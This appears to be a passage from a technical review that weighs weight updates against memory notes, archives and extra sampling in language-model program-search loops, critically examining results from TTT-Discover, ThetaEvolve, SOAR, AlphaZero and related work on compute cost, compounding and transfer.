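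This is probably for the same reason that ThetaEvolve failed without an archive. A model that always starts from scratch trains on attempts to write a whole fast kernel at once, few of which are good. With an archive, it trains on improvements to kernels that are already fast, and the better kernels become the next starting points. *CURIO* (2026), which uses both ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover as baselines, calls population search and policy learning complementary, and they clearly were on this kernel.

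This is the kind of feedback that compounding requires, but four final runtimes can't show that it grew stronger from round to round. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that both the average and the best score stagnated without training, so the trained loop must have pulled further ahead in the later rounds. That suggests compounding, but one good early update that got the search past a plateau could produce the same pattern. Only a comparison of successive checkpoints would distinguish the two explanations.

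Further runs show that the kind of training matters as much as its presence. All of these had an archive:

| Training objective | Choice of starting program | Best runtime (μs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full rule | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Full rule | 1,986 |
| Best outcomes, fixed $\beta$ | Full rule | 1,484 |
| Best outcomes, adaptive $\beta$ | Simple greedy rule | 1,329 |
| Best outcomes, adaptive $\beta$ | Full rule | 1,203 |

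Almost all of the advantage depended on rewarding the best outcomes, since training on the average reward was only 4% better than no training. The rule for choosing starting programs mattered less. A greedy rule that chooses at random a tenth of the time came within about 10% of the full rule's result, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that this run found a good kernel early by luck.

Each figure is the runtime of the best kernel from a single run on one task. The gap of 858 microseconds between the trained and frozen loops is large, but nobody knows how much it would vary from seed to seed. The researchers also chose their settings for the full system, and they concede that more tuning might improve the reduced versions.

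The archive's effect varies between problems. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) tested archives of the 1, 10, 20 or 30 best programs with three frozen models. A larger archive sometimes helped Qwen3-4B on circle packing. It made no consistent difference on the second autocorrelation inequality, and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller sibling of the model in the kernel run, scored so high from the start that it had little to gain. If the benefit of training depends on the archive, as it did for TriMul, it probably varies between problems too. The 42% figure comes from one kernel, but training without an archive also did worse than using an archive without training in ThetaEvolve's experiments, which supports the broad pattern.

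### What equal sample counts leave out

All three projects measure their budgets by the number of programs, which leaves out the computation used for training. As a rule of thumb, full training on a piece of text takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as generating it. The difference in time or money is usually smaller, because graphics processors can train on all the words of a text at once but must generate them one after another.

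EvoTune's training could add a lot of compute. In eight of the nine cases in the first table, its 50 best programs after 16,000 samples were better than the frozen loop's 50 best after 22,400. In those cases, training saved compute if the four updates up to that point used less than writing and testing another 6,400 programs. But each update starts from the original weights and goes over the accumulated data twice. Before filtering, the four updates could draw on 3,200, 6,400, 9,600 and 12,800 programs, so together they could process up to 64,000 programs, counting repeats. Filtering reduces that number, perhaps by a lot. Even so, EvoTune's lead at equal samples might well disappear at equal compute, unless testing the programs uses most of the compute. Surina and colleagues leave this trade-off for future work.

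ThetaEvolve's longer frozen runs make the comparison with training fairer. If the round counts are right, training the small model was the better use of compute on circle packing as long as a trained round used less than three times the compute of a frozen one. For the 8B model, the limit is about one and a half times. TTT-Discover's kernel experiment did not include a longer frozen run. Its frozen loop had stagnated, so more samples might not have helped much, but this is a guess.

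The extra computing needed for training matters less when evaluation also takes a lot of computing. On the mathematical problems, Yuksekgonul and colleagues allowed each program up to ten minutes to run. If every program ran that long, 25,600 programs would take more than 4,000 hours of computing before any training, so methods that sampled the same number of programs would use nearly the same amount of computing in total.

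Frozen systems can also use compute that the candidate count leaves out. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives a frozen system the same 33,280 candidates per run as ThetaEvolve, but that number excludes the calls the frozen system makes to maintain its memory. Another approach, used in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), is to train only a small model that suggests what to change and have a frozen model write the solution.

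## Whether memory or more sampling does as well as retraining

A frozen model can also use earlier results if it writes notes on what worked and the system adds them to later prompts. Or the system can skip both retraining and notes and spend the money on more candidates. If either approach does as well as retraining, a loop that retrains has no advantage over the best frozen loop, however much it outperforms a frozen loop with neither notes nor extra candidates.

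Wen and colleagues favor weight updates, and in their survey they credit one form of test-time training with "correcting misconceptions that no amount of frozen-weight iteration can reach". That can't be literally true of a search, because a language model assigns almost any program some probability, and a good note in the prompt can raise that probability a lot. The practical question is whether weight updates or notes raise it more for the same compute.

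### Test-Time Memory Evolution

*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026) tests the rival view inside TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. The researchers switched off the training, kept each system's archive rules and evaluator, and added a memory $M_t$ that the frozen model itself maintains:

$$M_{t+1} = U_{\text{mem}}(M_t, H_{t+1}), \qquad x_{t,i} \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid d, s_t, M_t).$$

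The generator is still frozen, but later rounds now draw on earlier experience through the notes as well as the archive. Such a loop could also compound its gains if better programs led to better notes.

The memory has two parts. One holds practical lessons about writing programs that run. A typical entry warns that a certain random-number function rejects a data-type argument, so the program should convert the result afterwards. The other part holds strategies that raised scores, such as averaging the gradients when the peak that a program is trying to lower occurs in several places at once. The procedure is as follows:

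1. Every two rounds, the model reads a summary of recent successes and failures and proposes up to three practical lessons. The system merges near-duplicates, drops lessons that haven't come up again for 20 rounds, and keeps at most 24.
2. In the same update, the model compares programs that beat their parents with those parents and writes down the idea behind each improvement. It then groups notes that share an idea into one strategy.
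3. Before each round of proposals, the model picks a strategy for every parent program, preferring ones it hasn't already assigned in that round, and turns it into a short instruction for that program.
4. Half of the candidates get the practical lessons and the instruction. The other half get only the lessons, which leaves room for new ideas.

A prompt shows at most 240 characters of each lesson, and an instruction is limited to 700 characters. The system therefore fits what it learned from up to 25,600 attempts into about a thousand words per prompt.

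The method's best score was better than that of test-time training in all nine comparisons, across five mathematical tasks. It also used 83 to 85% fewer arithmetic operations (FLOPs) with Qwen3-8B, the only model for which the researchers measured computation. The table shows how much training and memory each improved on the best score of the plain frozen loop. A minus sign means the trained loop did worse than the frozen one.

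| System and model | Task | Gain from training | Gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Minimum overlap | 0.000025 | 0.000030 |
| | First inequality | −0.00001 | 0.0009 |
| | Second inequality | 0.0024 | 0.0045 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Minimum overlap | 0.000069 | 0.000083 |
| | First inequality | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |
| | Second inequality | 0.0054 | 0.0071 |
| ThetaEvolve, 8B model | Second inequality | −0.0005 | 0.0008 |
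| | Third inequality | 0.026 | 0.055 |
| | Matrix | 0.005 | 0.009 |

### How far to trust the nine wins

Memory beat training in all nine cases, but mostly by very little. Its lead was under 1% of the score in eight cases, and under 0.01% in three of those. Small margins can matter on these problems, where records often move by a few units in the fifth decimal place, so it is fairer to compare how much each method gained over the frozen loop. In the seven cases where training helped at all, memory's gain ranged from 4% larger than training's to about twice as large. In the other two, the frozen loop with no memory equalled or beat the trained one.

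The researchers ran the frozen and memory versions themselves but copied the trained figures from the original papers. Every figure is the best result found, with no error bar. For the ThetaEvolve tasks, they ran one seed, while the copied figures seem to be the best of three, since the averages Wang and colleagues reported are worse. This makes the test harder for memory. But the plain frozen loop also did much better in the new runs than in the old ones. On the third inequality it reached 1.519, whereas Wang and colleagues' frozen runs averaged 1.550 over the same number of rounds. That difference of 0.031 is larger than memory's lead over training (0.029), and the difference between the frozen runs also exceeds memory's lead on the other two ThetaEvolve tasks. Luck or a small change in the set-up could therefore explain the lead.

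Testing the two memories separately gave equally erratic results. With gpt-oss-120b on the first inequality, removing either memory lost at least nine tenths of the gain, but on minimum overlap, either one alone kept nearly all of it. The memories might interact on one problem and not the other, but large chance variation between runs would look the same.

Still, the results consistently favour memory, which passed the trained loop's final score within 25 of the 50 rounds in all six TTT-Discover comparisons. There is fairly good evidence that memory can match training on these problems, but only weak evidence that it is better. The five tasks also cover a narrow range, since in all of them the program builds a mathematical object by numerical optimisation. Many useful tricks for that can be stated in a sentence, and memory may do less well where the skill is harder to put into words.

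Combining memory with training did worse than either method alone on both the second inequality and minimum overlap. With Qwen3-8B on the second inequality, memory alone scored 0.9492, training alone 0.9472, neither 0.9448 and both together 0.9441. On minimum overlap, the combination still did better than using neither. One possible reason is that the model being trained also had to write the notes and choose the strategies, but its reward came only from the programs, so training may have made it worse at keeping notes. Using a frozen copy of the model to handle the memory would test this.

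### More sampling on KernelBench

Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, argues for spending the whole budget on sampling. The experiments use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model rewrites a standard neural-network operation as a faster GPU kernel. A sample succeeds if the kernel is correct and faster than the reference version. Barnes first trained gpt-oss-120b on 80 of these tasks, then compared two ways of using 320 samples on five new ones. The first was to draw 64 independent samples per task. The second was to make one to five reinforcement-learning updates, drawing 32 samples per task before each, and Barnes reported the best checkpoint.

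The best checkpoint succeeded on 30.6% of its samples, averaged over three seeds, compared with 53.3% for a single sample from the unadapted model. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a few updates made the model much worse. Barnes attributes this to over-sharpening, a form of diversity collapse.

But the unadapted model's success rate is oddly unstable. On the same five tasks, the paper also gives it as 39.8%, 37.5% and 31.9%. The lowest and highest of these figures are almost as far apart as the trained and unadapted models in the main result. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, one update raised the success rate to 55.0%, higher than any of the unadapted model's figures, though with only one seed. On five harder tasks, the trained model was 20.6 points behind the sampling baseline, but it was already 19.4 points behind before the first update. A few updates clearly brought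 no reliable benefit here, but it is much less clear that they did harm.

The paper's headline compares the 30.6% with a 90% success rate for sampling, but the comparison isn't valid because the two figures measure different things. The 90% is the share of 20 tasks on which at least one of 64 samples succeeded, while the 30.6% is the share of individual samples that succeeded, measured on five of those tasks. In the one training run with a full breakdown, every batch of 32 samples contained at least one success on each of the five tasks. That run therefore scored 100% by the measure used for the 90%, as did plain sampling on the same five tasks.

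Yuksekgonul and colleagues report a best-of-25,600 baseline for every TTT-Discover application, with the same model and the same number of samples as the trained run. Barnes states that TTT-Discover has no best-of-N comparison under matched compute, which is correct because the baseline leaves out the compute used for training. But Barnes's own comparison matches samples in the same way.

TTT-Discover used 25,600 samples on one problem, while Barnes used 320 across five, so TTT-Discover had 400 times as many samples per problem. Barnes also used ordinary reinforcement learning on the average reward, with no archive. In the TriMul experiments, those two choices nearly eliminated the benefit of training. The KernelBench result therefore fits the TTT-Discover results quite well, but as Barnes acknowledges, we can learn little from it about long runs with an archive.

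### Training only the adviser

Guidance-TTT, the system in *Evolving in Thought Space* (October 2026), splits the generator into two models. A small model reads summaries of a stored program and its score, then suggests a change in plain language. A much larger frozen model, GLM-5.2, writes the new version from the suggestion and the full program. The system uses the evaluator's score to train only the small model, with TTT-Discover's objective. A run has 30 rounds of 128 candidates, or 3,840 in all.

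The main controls vary the role of an 8-billion-parameter model but keep the number of candidates the same. Polyomino packing means fitting irregular pieces made of squares into the smallest possible rectangle.

| Role of the 8B model | Polyomino packing (higher is better) | TriMul kernel (μs, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, trained | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Adviser, frozen | 84.85 | 1,257 |
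| Adviser, trained, with a second program's summary in the prompt | 82.12 | 1,167 |
| Writes whole programs, trained | 41.63 | 9,665 |

Training the adviser raised the packing score by 7 points, enough to pass the best human solution (89.10), and cut the kernel's runtime by 2.5%. On both tasks, adding a second summary to the prompt changed the result more than training did, improving one and worsening the other. The choice of frozen model mattered at least as much, with the packing score falling to 83.19 when gpt-oss-120b wrote the programs instead of GLM-5.2. Each configuration had only one search, so these differences are suggestive at best, but the one in the last row is too large to dismiss. On these two problems, training a small model to write the programs worked much less well than having a strong model write them.

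Splitting the generator also makes the adviser's reward depend on how well the other model carries out its advice. More than a third of the TriMul candidates failed the evaluator's checks. In one round of the packing search, two suggestions asked for the same mechanism. The program written from one failed to compile and earned zero, while the program written from the other scored 91.3. The update made the suggestion behind the failed program less likely, even though nothing was evidently wrong with the idea.

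### Research tasks with a hidden test

In a kernel search, the best-scoring program is usually the one the user wants. But a new machine-learning method should also work in settings that the search never tried. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 140 tasks that require such methods. In one experiment, the search had access to two of a task's three settings but not the third.

When TTT-Discover's training was run on two optimisation tasks, scores on the visible settings held steady or rose, while scores on the hidden setting fell. OpenEvolve, which does not retrain its generator, overfitted in the same way. The likely cause is therefore heavy optimisation against too few settings, whichever part of the system adapts.

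The experiment doesn't show which approach is better, partly because training used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters while the frozen searches used the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. The training runs also had only one seed and 50 updates of four samples each (200 samples in total), and comparing four answers at a time gives reinforcement learning very little signal to learn from. Lyu and colleagues found that extra sampling and longer exploration with the frozen model often raised the best score on the simpler tasks, but the gains levelled off quickly, and neither matched the best human method on a harder deep-learning task.

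### What each option costs

Three of these projects published costs:

| Comparison | With weight updates | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training or memory, Qwen3-8B, 25,600 candidates each | 26–33 × 10¹⁸ operations, 11.7–12.7 hours | 4–6 × 10¹⁸ operations, 4.9–6.7 hours |
| One update or plain sampling on KernelBench, 320 samples each | About 60 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Training the 120B model that writes packing programs, or only an 8B adviser | $283 for a score of 83.72 | $120 for a score of 83.19 |

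In the first row, training takes about six times as many operations as memory but only about twice as long. The memory figures include the extra calls for keeping notes and choosing strategies. Neither set of figures includes evaluation.

Suppose that proposing a candidate costs $g$ without training and $mg$ with it, and that evaluating one costs $e$. At equal numbers of candidates, the trained loop then costs

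$$\frac{mg+e}{g+e}$$

times as much as the frozen one. With $m = 6$, the ratio is 6 if evaluation is free, 3.5 if evaluation costs as much as proposing, and 1.05 if it costs a hundred times as much. The mathematical tasks allowed each program up to 1,000 seconds. If many programs used their full time, the 83 to 85% saving in model computation would be a much smaller saving on the whole bill.

Guidance-TTT cost 58% less than training the 120B model, but it also tried only 3,840 candidates, against 25,600. Each candidate cost about 3.1 cents with the small adviser and 1.1 cents with the large model, so the saving evidently came from trying fewer of them. The two runs used different hardware and services, so the prices aren't strictly comparable. The runs also don't show how well the 120B model would have done if its training had stopped at 3,840 candidates.

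None of these projects compares retraining, memory and plain sampling on the same problem with the same budget. Based on the figures in the first row, a loop with a frozen generator could make several times as many proposals for the price of a trained run, if evaluation were cheap. Retraining would have to outperform a frozen loop that makes those extra proposals.

### When weight updates seem to pay

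How much a model gains from training seems to depend more on its room for improvement than on its size. In ThetaEvolve, training helped the 1.5B model a lot on circle packing and the 8B model hardly at all, but the frozen 8B model had almost no room left to improve on that task. In the memory comparison, the larger model gained more, as training added more to the 120B model than to the 8B model on all three tasks they shared.

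A stronger frozen model can also make up for the lack of training. *Evolving in Thought Space* includes timings of several TriMul kernels on the same hardware and software. TTT-Discover's kernel, from a trained gpt-oss-120b, took 1,262 microseconds. K-Search's, from frozen GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, took 1,131, and CORAL's, from a group of frozen GLM-5.2 agents with a shared memory, took 1,180. But OpenEvolve's kernel, from the same GLM-5.2, took 2,152, so a good model isn't enough by itself. The systems also had different budgets.

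General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model searches. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 frozen models on eight tasks, with 300 proposals per run and two runs for each model on each task. Models that solved a task about equally well at the first attempt often reached very different final results. How often a model's edits improved on their parents predicted its final result better than its first attempts did. Letting a model that was worse at such edits write some of the proposals sharply worsened results on two of three tasks. Training from an archive practises this skill on the problem at hand, so it should help most where a model can write valid programs but seldom improves a good one. That is an inference, since the study trained no models.

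Barnes proposes another distinction, based on the density of the reward. On this view, a kernel's speed gives so much information per sample that training stops helping after one or two updates, whereas problems with rare successes benefit from longer training. The TriMul run is a counterexample, because its reward was also based on speed and training still helped over 50 updates. The KernelBench tasks were simply easier, and 16 samples almost always included a success. No experiment here varies only the density of the reward. If successes are very rare, memory may even work better than retraining, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group of candidates that all score zero, while their error messages can still produce a useful note.

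The length of the run matters more clearly. Training hasn't beaten plain sampling when it makes only a few updates on a few hundred samples. Its convincing gains come from runs, such as the one on TriMul, that use thousands of candidates, an archive and a problem where the loop with a frozen model has stalled. The memory comparison covers only mathematical problems, where training had much less to add. Running Test-Time Memory Evolution on TriMul, with the same 120B model and several seeds, would be a far harder test of whether notes can replace weight updates.

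## Whether the learning carries over to later rounds and new problems

TTT-Discover starts every run from the original model, so gains can build up within a problem but not from one problem to the next. At around $500 a run, solving a hundred problems would cost about $50,000, with no savings on the later ones.

How much this matters depends on what share of the learning would be useful on other problems. Suppose, for illustration, that training on each problem makes the generator 50% more productive on that problem. If all of that gain carried over to later problems, the generator would be about 58 times as productive after ten problems. If only a tenth carried over, each problem would leave a lasting gain of 5%, and the generator would be about 1.6 times as productive after ten.

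### Reusing a trained checkpoint

In the checkpoint test, Wang and colleagues froze ThetaEvolve's 1.5B model after 150 rounds of training on circle packing (76,800 programs) and ran the search again, both on circle packing and on problems the model had not trained on. On circle packing, the new search improved faster than the training runs had, presumably because its weights had already been trained for 150 rounds. Its best score was higher than the original model's but slightly below the full training run's.

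The checkpoint was also tested on two other tasks, apparently the third autocorrelation inequality and the matrix problem, the only others on which the small model was trained. On average, it did much better than the original model, and it often matched or beat models trained on those tasks. Its best results were only slightly better than the original model's, so the training may mainly have prevented bad runs.

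The evidence is direct, but it comes from a single checkpoint, taken from the best of Wang and colleagues' three training runs. They repeated the searches with several seeds (three in the main experiments). The other two training runs had done clearly worse, so a typical checkpoint might carry over less well.

It is also unclear what the model learned. All three tasks ask for a Python program that optimises numbers within a time limit, so a model that had only learned to write programs that run without crashing would improve on all of them. The earlier control, which rewarded correct formatting, doesn't rule this out, because it gave full reward to programs that crashed. The test also used only one checkpoint, so it shows an improvement but not whether gains compound.

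### Training on hundreds of problems at once

The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that searching is a partly separate skill from solving a task outright. If so, training on many searches could teach it. *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (2024), an early attempt, fine-tuned a small language model on the steps a simple hill-climbing algorithm took on two test functions. In almost every case, the tuned model did slightly better than both the untuned model and the hill climber, including on a function not in the training data.

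Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, tried this on a much larger scale. They ran OpenEvolve on 371 optimisation tasks, with a 397-billion-parameter model writing the edits. After filtering, they had 156,731 records, each with a parent program, its history and the new program. About 39% of the edits raised the score, 19% left it unchanged and 41% lowered it. They trained four smaller models to reproduce the edits that raised the score, using only 30,445 records from 355 tasks so that a few families of tasks wouldn't dominate the data.

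The trained models then wrote the edits in new OpenEvolve searches of 100 steps each. Lee and colleagues report an average gain of about 10% on 22 held-out tasks, but this figure seems to come from the largest model on ten of them. The medians below are for the same ten tasks:

| Model | Average gain | Median gain | Largest gain | Tasks that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 22.5% (circle packing) | 2 |
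| 4B | 3.4% | 1.6% | 74.3% (transactions) | 1 |
| 8B | 3.2% | 2.0% | 10.9% (matrix) | 0 |
| 9B | 10.2% | 1.9% | 65.1% (circle packing) | 1 |

Scores rose in 36 of the 40 comparisons, so some of the learning clearly carried over. But the median gain is at most about 2%, and most of the 9B model's average gain comes from circle packing, where its score rose from 1.17 to 1.94. Before training, it scored lower on that task than the 4B model (1.68), so its low starting score was probably due to bad luck.

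Percentage gains are a poor measure of progress here. The 9B model improved by only 1.1% on minimum overlap, but this closed 96% of the gap to the best human result. Its 65% improvement on circle packing closed about half of the gap.

The number of training tasks also mattered. When Lee and colleagues increased it from 15 to 355, held-out performance rose by 14.1% on average.

The smaller models learned from a much larger teacher, though, not from their own searches. They may have learned to program better rather than to search better. An 8B model trained on all the teacher's edits, good and bad, did worse than the untrained model on all three tasks in that experiment, so indiscriminate copying wasn't enough. Separating search skill from programming skill would still take another control, in which the same models train on ordinary programs written by the same teacher.

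The models were also trained for only one round, so the result is a single gain. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a process in which each round depends on earlier results and amplifies them. To meet that definition, the trained models would have to run the next set of searches and learn from those.

The fine-tuned model's advantage nearly disappeared when the models could also train during the search. With frozen 8B models, the best minimum-overlap scores were 0.4036 for the original and 0.3812 for the fine-tuned version (lower is better). With test-time training, they were 0.380956 and 0.380948. On two circle-packing problems, both versions reached the same score. The earlier training may have saved some work at the start, but it made almost no difference to the final scores, which are close to the best known for these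 problems.

### When learning carries over badly

Training on one kind of problem can also make a model worse at another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. On a puzzle called BoxNet, for example, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, while the Gemma model's fell.

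Their explanation is that training changes which strategies a model prefers, and that the new preferences spread to problems that look similar to the model. In a simplified model with one training problem $x$ and a new problem $x'$, the probability of choosing strategy $z$ becomes

$$\pi_t(z\mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z\mid x')\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x)}{\pi_0(z\mid x)}\right]^{c},$$

where $c$ measures how strongly the features of the two problems overlap. Suppose a model chooses equally often between two strategies, and training raises the first to 90% on the training problem. The odds there go from 1:1 to 9:1. If $c$ is one half, the odds on the new problem become 3:1, so the model uses the first strategy 75% of the time. That helps if the first strategy works on the new problem. If only the second works, the model's chance of choosing a valid strategy has dropped from 50% to 25%.

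This fits the ThetaEvolve result, because similar numerical optimisation methods probably work well on circle packing and the other two tasks. It gives much less reason to expect a model trained on circle packing to write better GPU kernels.

Learning by imitation, as in *Evolution Fine-Tuning*, may be riskier. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model got worse on every task outside mathematics, while the smaller Qwen model got worse on many but improved on some. All the models in *Evolution Fine-Tuning* were Qwen models learning from a Qwen teacher, so its gains might not extend to other model families.

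### SOAR: four rounds of search and retraining

A test of whether updates build on one another needs several rounds, with a measurement after each. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, ran such a test on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second. In their system, SOAR, a language model writes the rule as a Python function. A round has four steps:

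1. For each of 400 training puzzles, the model writes 3,000 programs from scratch.
2. It makes 3,000 attempts to repair programs that failed, with their wrong outputs in the prompt.
3. The system picks up to 50 programs and 50 successful repairs per puzzle as training examples.
4. It retrains the original model on these examples, and the retrained model starts the next round.

Half of the 50 programs come from the worst attempts. A program that fails its puzzle still produces output grids from the input grids, so SOAR replaces the puzzle's correct outputs with those. The failed program is then a correct solution to a different puzzle, so the model can learn even from puzzles it hasn't solved.

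SOAR starts each search from scratch. Only the weights carry over from one round to the next, apart from one worked example in the prompt, taken from another puzzle. This makes SOAR a cleaner test than ThetaEvolve, where an archive of good programs grows alongside the training.

Four rounds of retraining raised the share of training puzzles that the study's five models solved by 19 to 27 percentage points. All five kept improving, though gains tended to slow in later rounds. In a separate experiment, the first retraining raised the 14B model's score from 34.8% to 44.4%. If the four-round run began with the same gain, the first round accounted for 9.6 of the model's 24 points, and the other three averaged 4.8 points each.

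More sampling alone would not have produced this improvement. Search with the frozen 7B model levelled off after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle. Pourcel and colleagues ran it to 12,600 attempts, to match the compute of a first search, a retraining and a second search, and it still ended far below the retrained model. They estimate that retraining takes about 5% as much compute as a search. That estimate seems to count one pass through the training data, and they made three, so 15% is probably closer. The difference hardly matters, because spending that compute on more search would gain little once the search has levelled off.

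The frozen loop had stalled while the retrained one kept gaining, so the retrained loop's lead grew from round to round even as its gains shrank. This looks like compounding without acceleration. However, the model trains on correct programs for puzzles it will see again in the next round. It could solve a puzzle once by luck, memorise the program and reproduce it from then on, in which case the weights would just be storing earlier solutions.

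The 400 test puzzles, which the models had not trained on, are a better measure of skill. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Model | Frozen | Retrained on its own programs | Retrained on all five models' programs | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
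| Qwen 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

Each model scored 2 to 9 points higher on new puzzles after training on its own programs, so some of the learning carried over. Training on the pooled programs of all five models raised scores by about 14 to 19 points. The pooled data also came from more rounds, so the two columns don't isolate the benefit of several models, but they suggest that a model gains a lot from solutions it would not have found itself.

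The last column shows that the loop can continue without an answer key. In those two rounds, the system chose its training examples by how well programs fitted the example grids and how many programs agreed on the answer. This added another 3 to 5 points.

When Pourcel and colleagues trained SOAR's 14B model only to repair programs, the share of puzzles it solved by writing programs from scratch rose from 29.7% to 39.2%. Training only on writing raised that share to 36.5% and made the model slightly worse at repairs. A loop that trains on improvements to existing programs, as ThetaEvolve does, may therefore teach more general skills than one that trains on finished solutions.

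Pooling all five models' answers gave the best result on the test puzzles, 52%. A stronger model can score higher without retraining. Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes an evolutionary search in which Grok-4 writes the rules in plain English. The search scored 79.6% on the same generation of ARC, though possibly on a different set of puzzles.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

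SOAR follows a general scheme called *expert iteration*, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced with the board game Hex. A neural network suggests moves instantly, and a search improves on its suggestions by looking ahead. The network then learns to suggest the improved moves straight away, which gives the next search a better starting point. In symbols,

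$$\pi_t^{+} = \text{search}(\pi_{\theta_t}), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi_t^{+}(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big],$$

where $s$ is a position, $a$ a move and $\pi_t^{+}$ the search's improved choice of moves. The second step closely resembles the refit in the cross-entropy method. In many versions, the network also learns to estimate who is winning, so the search doesn't have to play every line to the end. The cycle can continue for as long as the search finds better moves than the network does. Once $\pi_t^{+}$ equals $\pi_{\theta_t}$, there is nothing left to learn from it.

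AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the strongest case of learning that carries over. According to *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), it uses tree search to improve on its network's moves and trains the network on the results of games against itself. It reached superhuman strength in all three games.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) plots AlphaZero's playing strength during training. In chess, AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after about four hours, or 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. Its strength rose steeply at first and much more slowly in the second half of training. The whole run took about nine hours. Generating the games occupied 5,000 specialised chips for around 45,000 chip-hours in total, not counting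 the training itself.

These curves are close to an ideal test for compounding because they compare successive checkpoints that have the same time per move and no archive of good moves to start from. The later networks could only have become so strong by learning from games that earlier updates had improved, so the updates built on one another through hundreds of thousands of steps. The gains didn't accelerate, at least on the Elo scale, which measures strength by expected results between players.

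AlphaZero had advantages that few searches for programs or proteins share. The rules give the exact result of every game with very little computation, and the opponent improves along with the player, so the training problems never become too easy. Its learning stayed within one game, because DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each of chess, shogi and Go.

### Two earlier language-model loops

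Before the current search systems, researchers trained language models in a similar cycle that used sampling instead of tree search. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers and retrained the original model on it. On two-digit addition, one round raised accuracy from under 1% to 32%. After 16 rounds, accuracy across sums of different lengths was 89.5%.

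In one version of the experiment, the model did badly on sums of $n$ digits until it did well on sums of $n-1$ digits. This is a clear case of compounding, because learning the shorter sums let the model produce correct training examples for the longer ones. It also depends on having problems that get harder in small steps.

SOAR lacks an important control, a version that retrains only once, on several rounds' worth of programs from the original model. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports this comparison for a method called ReST-EM. On competition mathematics, the model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, while a single round with three times as many solutions from the original model gave 40.3%. Repeated retraining therefore helped more than the extra data alone, but by less than two points. On programming problems, most of the gain came from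 the first round, and a second round made the results worse.

### Curves that flatten

With modern reinforcement learning, a model may go through thousands of small updates, so researchers fit a curve to the whole run instead of listing gains by round. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this one for the success rate $R$ after an amount of compute $C$:

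$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

In the fitted curve, $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ the steepness. An 8B model was trained on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours and tested on held-out problems. The curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. In a comparison of training recipes, the best had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02.

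Any success-rate curve has to flatten eventually, because the rate can't exceed one, but these flattened well below one, with many problems in the set still unsolved. In one experiment, the best recipe had a steepness $B$ of about 2. At $B=2$, the model has made 90% of its gain at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99% at ten times, so reaching 99% takes more than three times as much compute as reaching 90%.

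The formula does contain a period of acceleration. If $B$ is above one, improvement per GPU-hour rises until

$$\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^{B} = \frac{B-1}{B+1},$$

which for $B=2$ is when the model has made a quarter of its eventual gain. From then on it falls. However, Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits, because including them made the results less stable. The formula is therefore weak evidence for acceleration in the early part of a run.

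Not every run flattens when this curve predicts it will. Cheng and colleagues fitted the curve and a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount, to the first 200 steps of two runs. Both curves fitted very well. They then continued the runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the simpler curve, while the run on mathematics and code flattened. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

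Even the simpler curve implies that progress slows. If each doubling adds the same amount, the second 1,000 GPU-hours add as much as the next 2,000, and improvement per GPU-hour falls in proportion to $1/C$. Neither curve can show whether updates build on one another, because neither experiment compares checkpoints that learn from the same data. The models also trained on a fixed set of problems, whereas a search with an archive keeps creating new starting points. A search loop's gains therefore may not flatten at the same rate.

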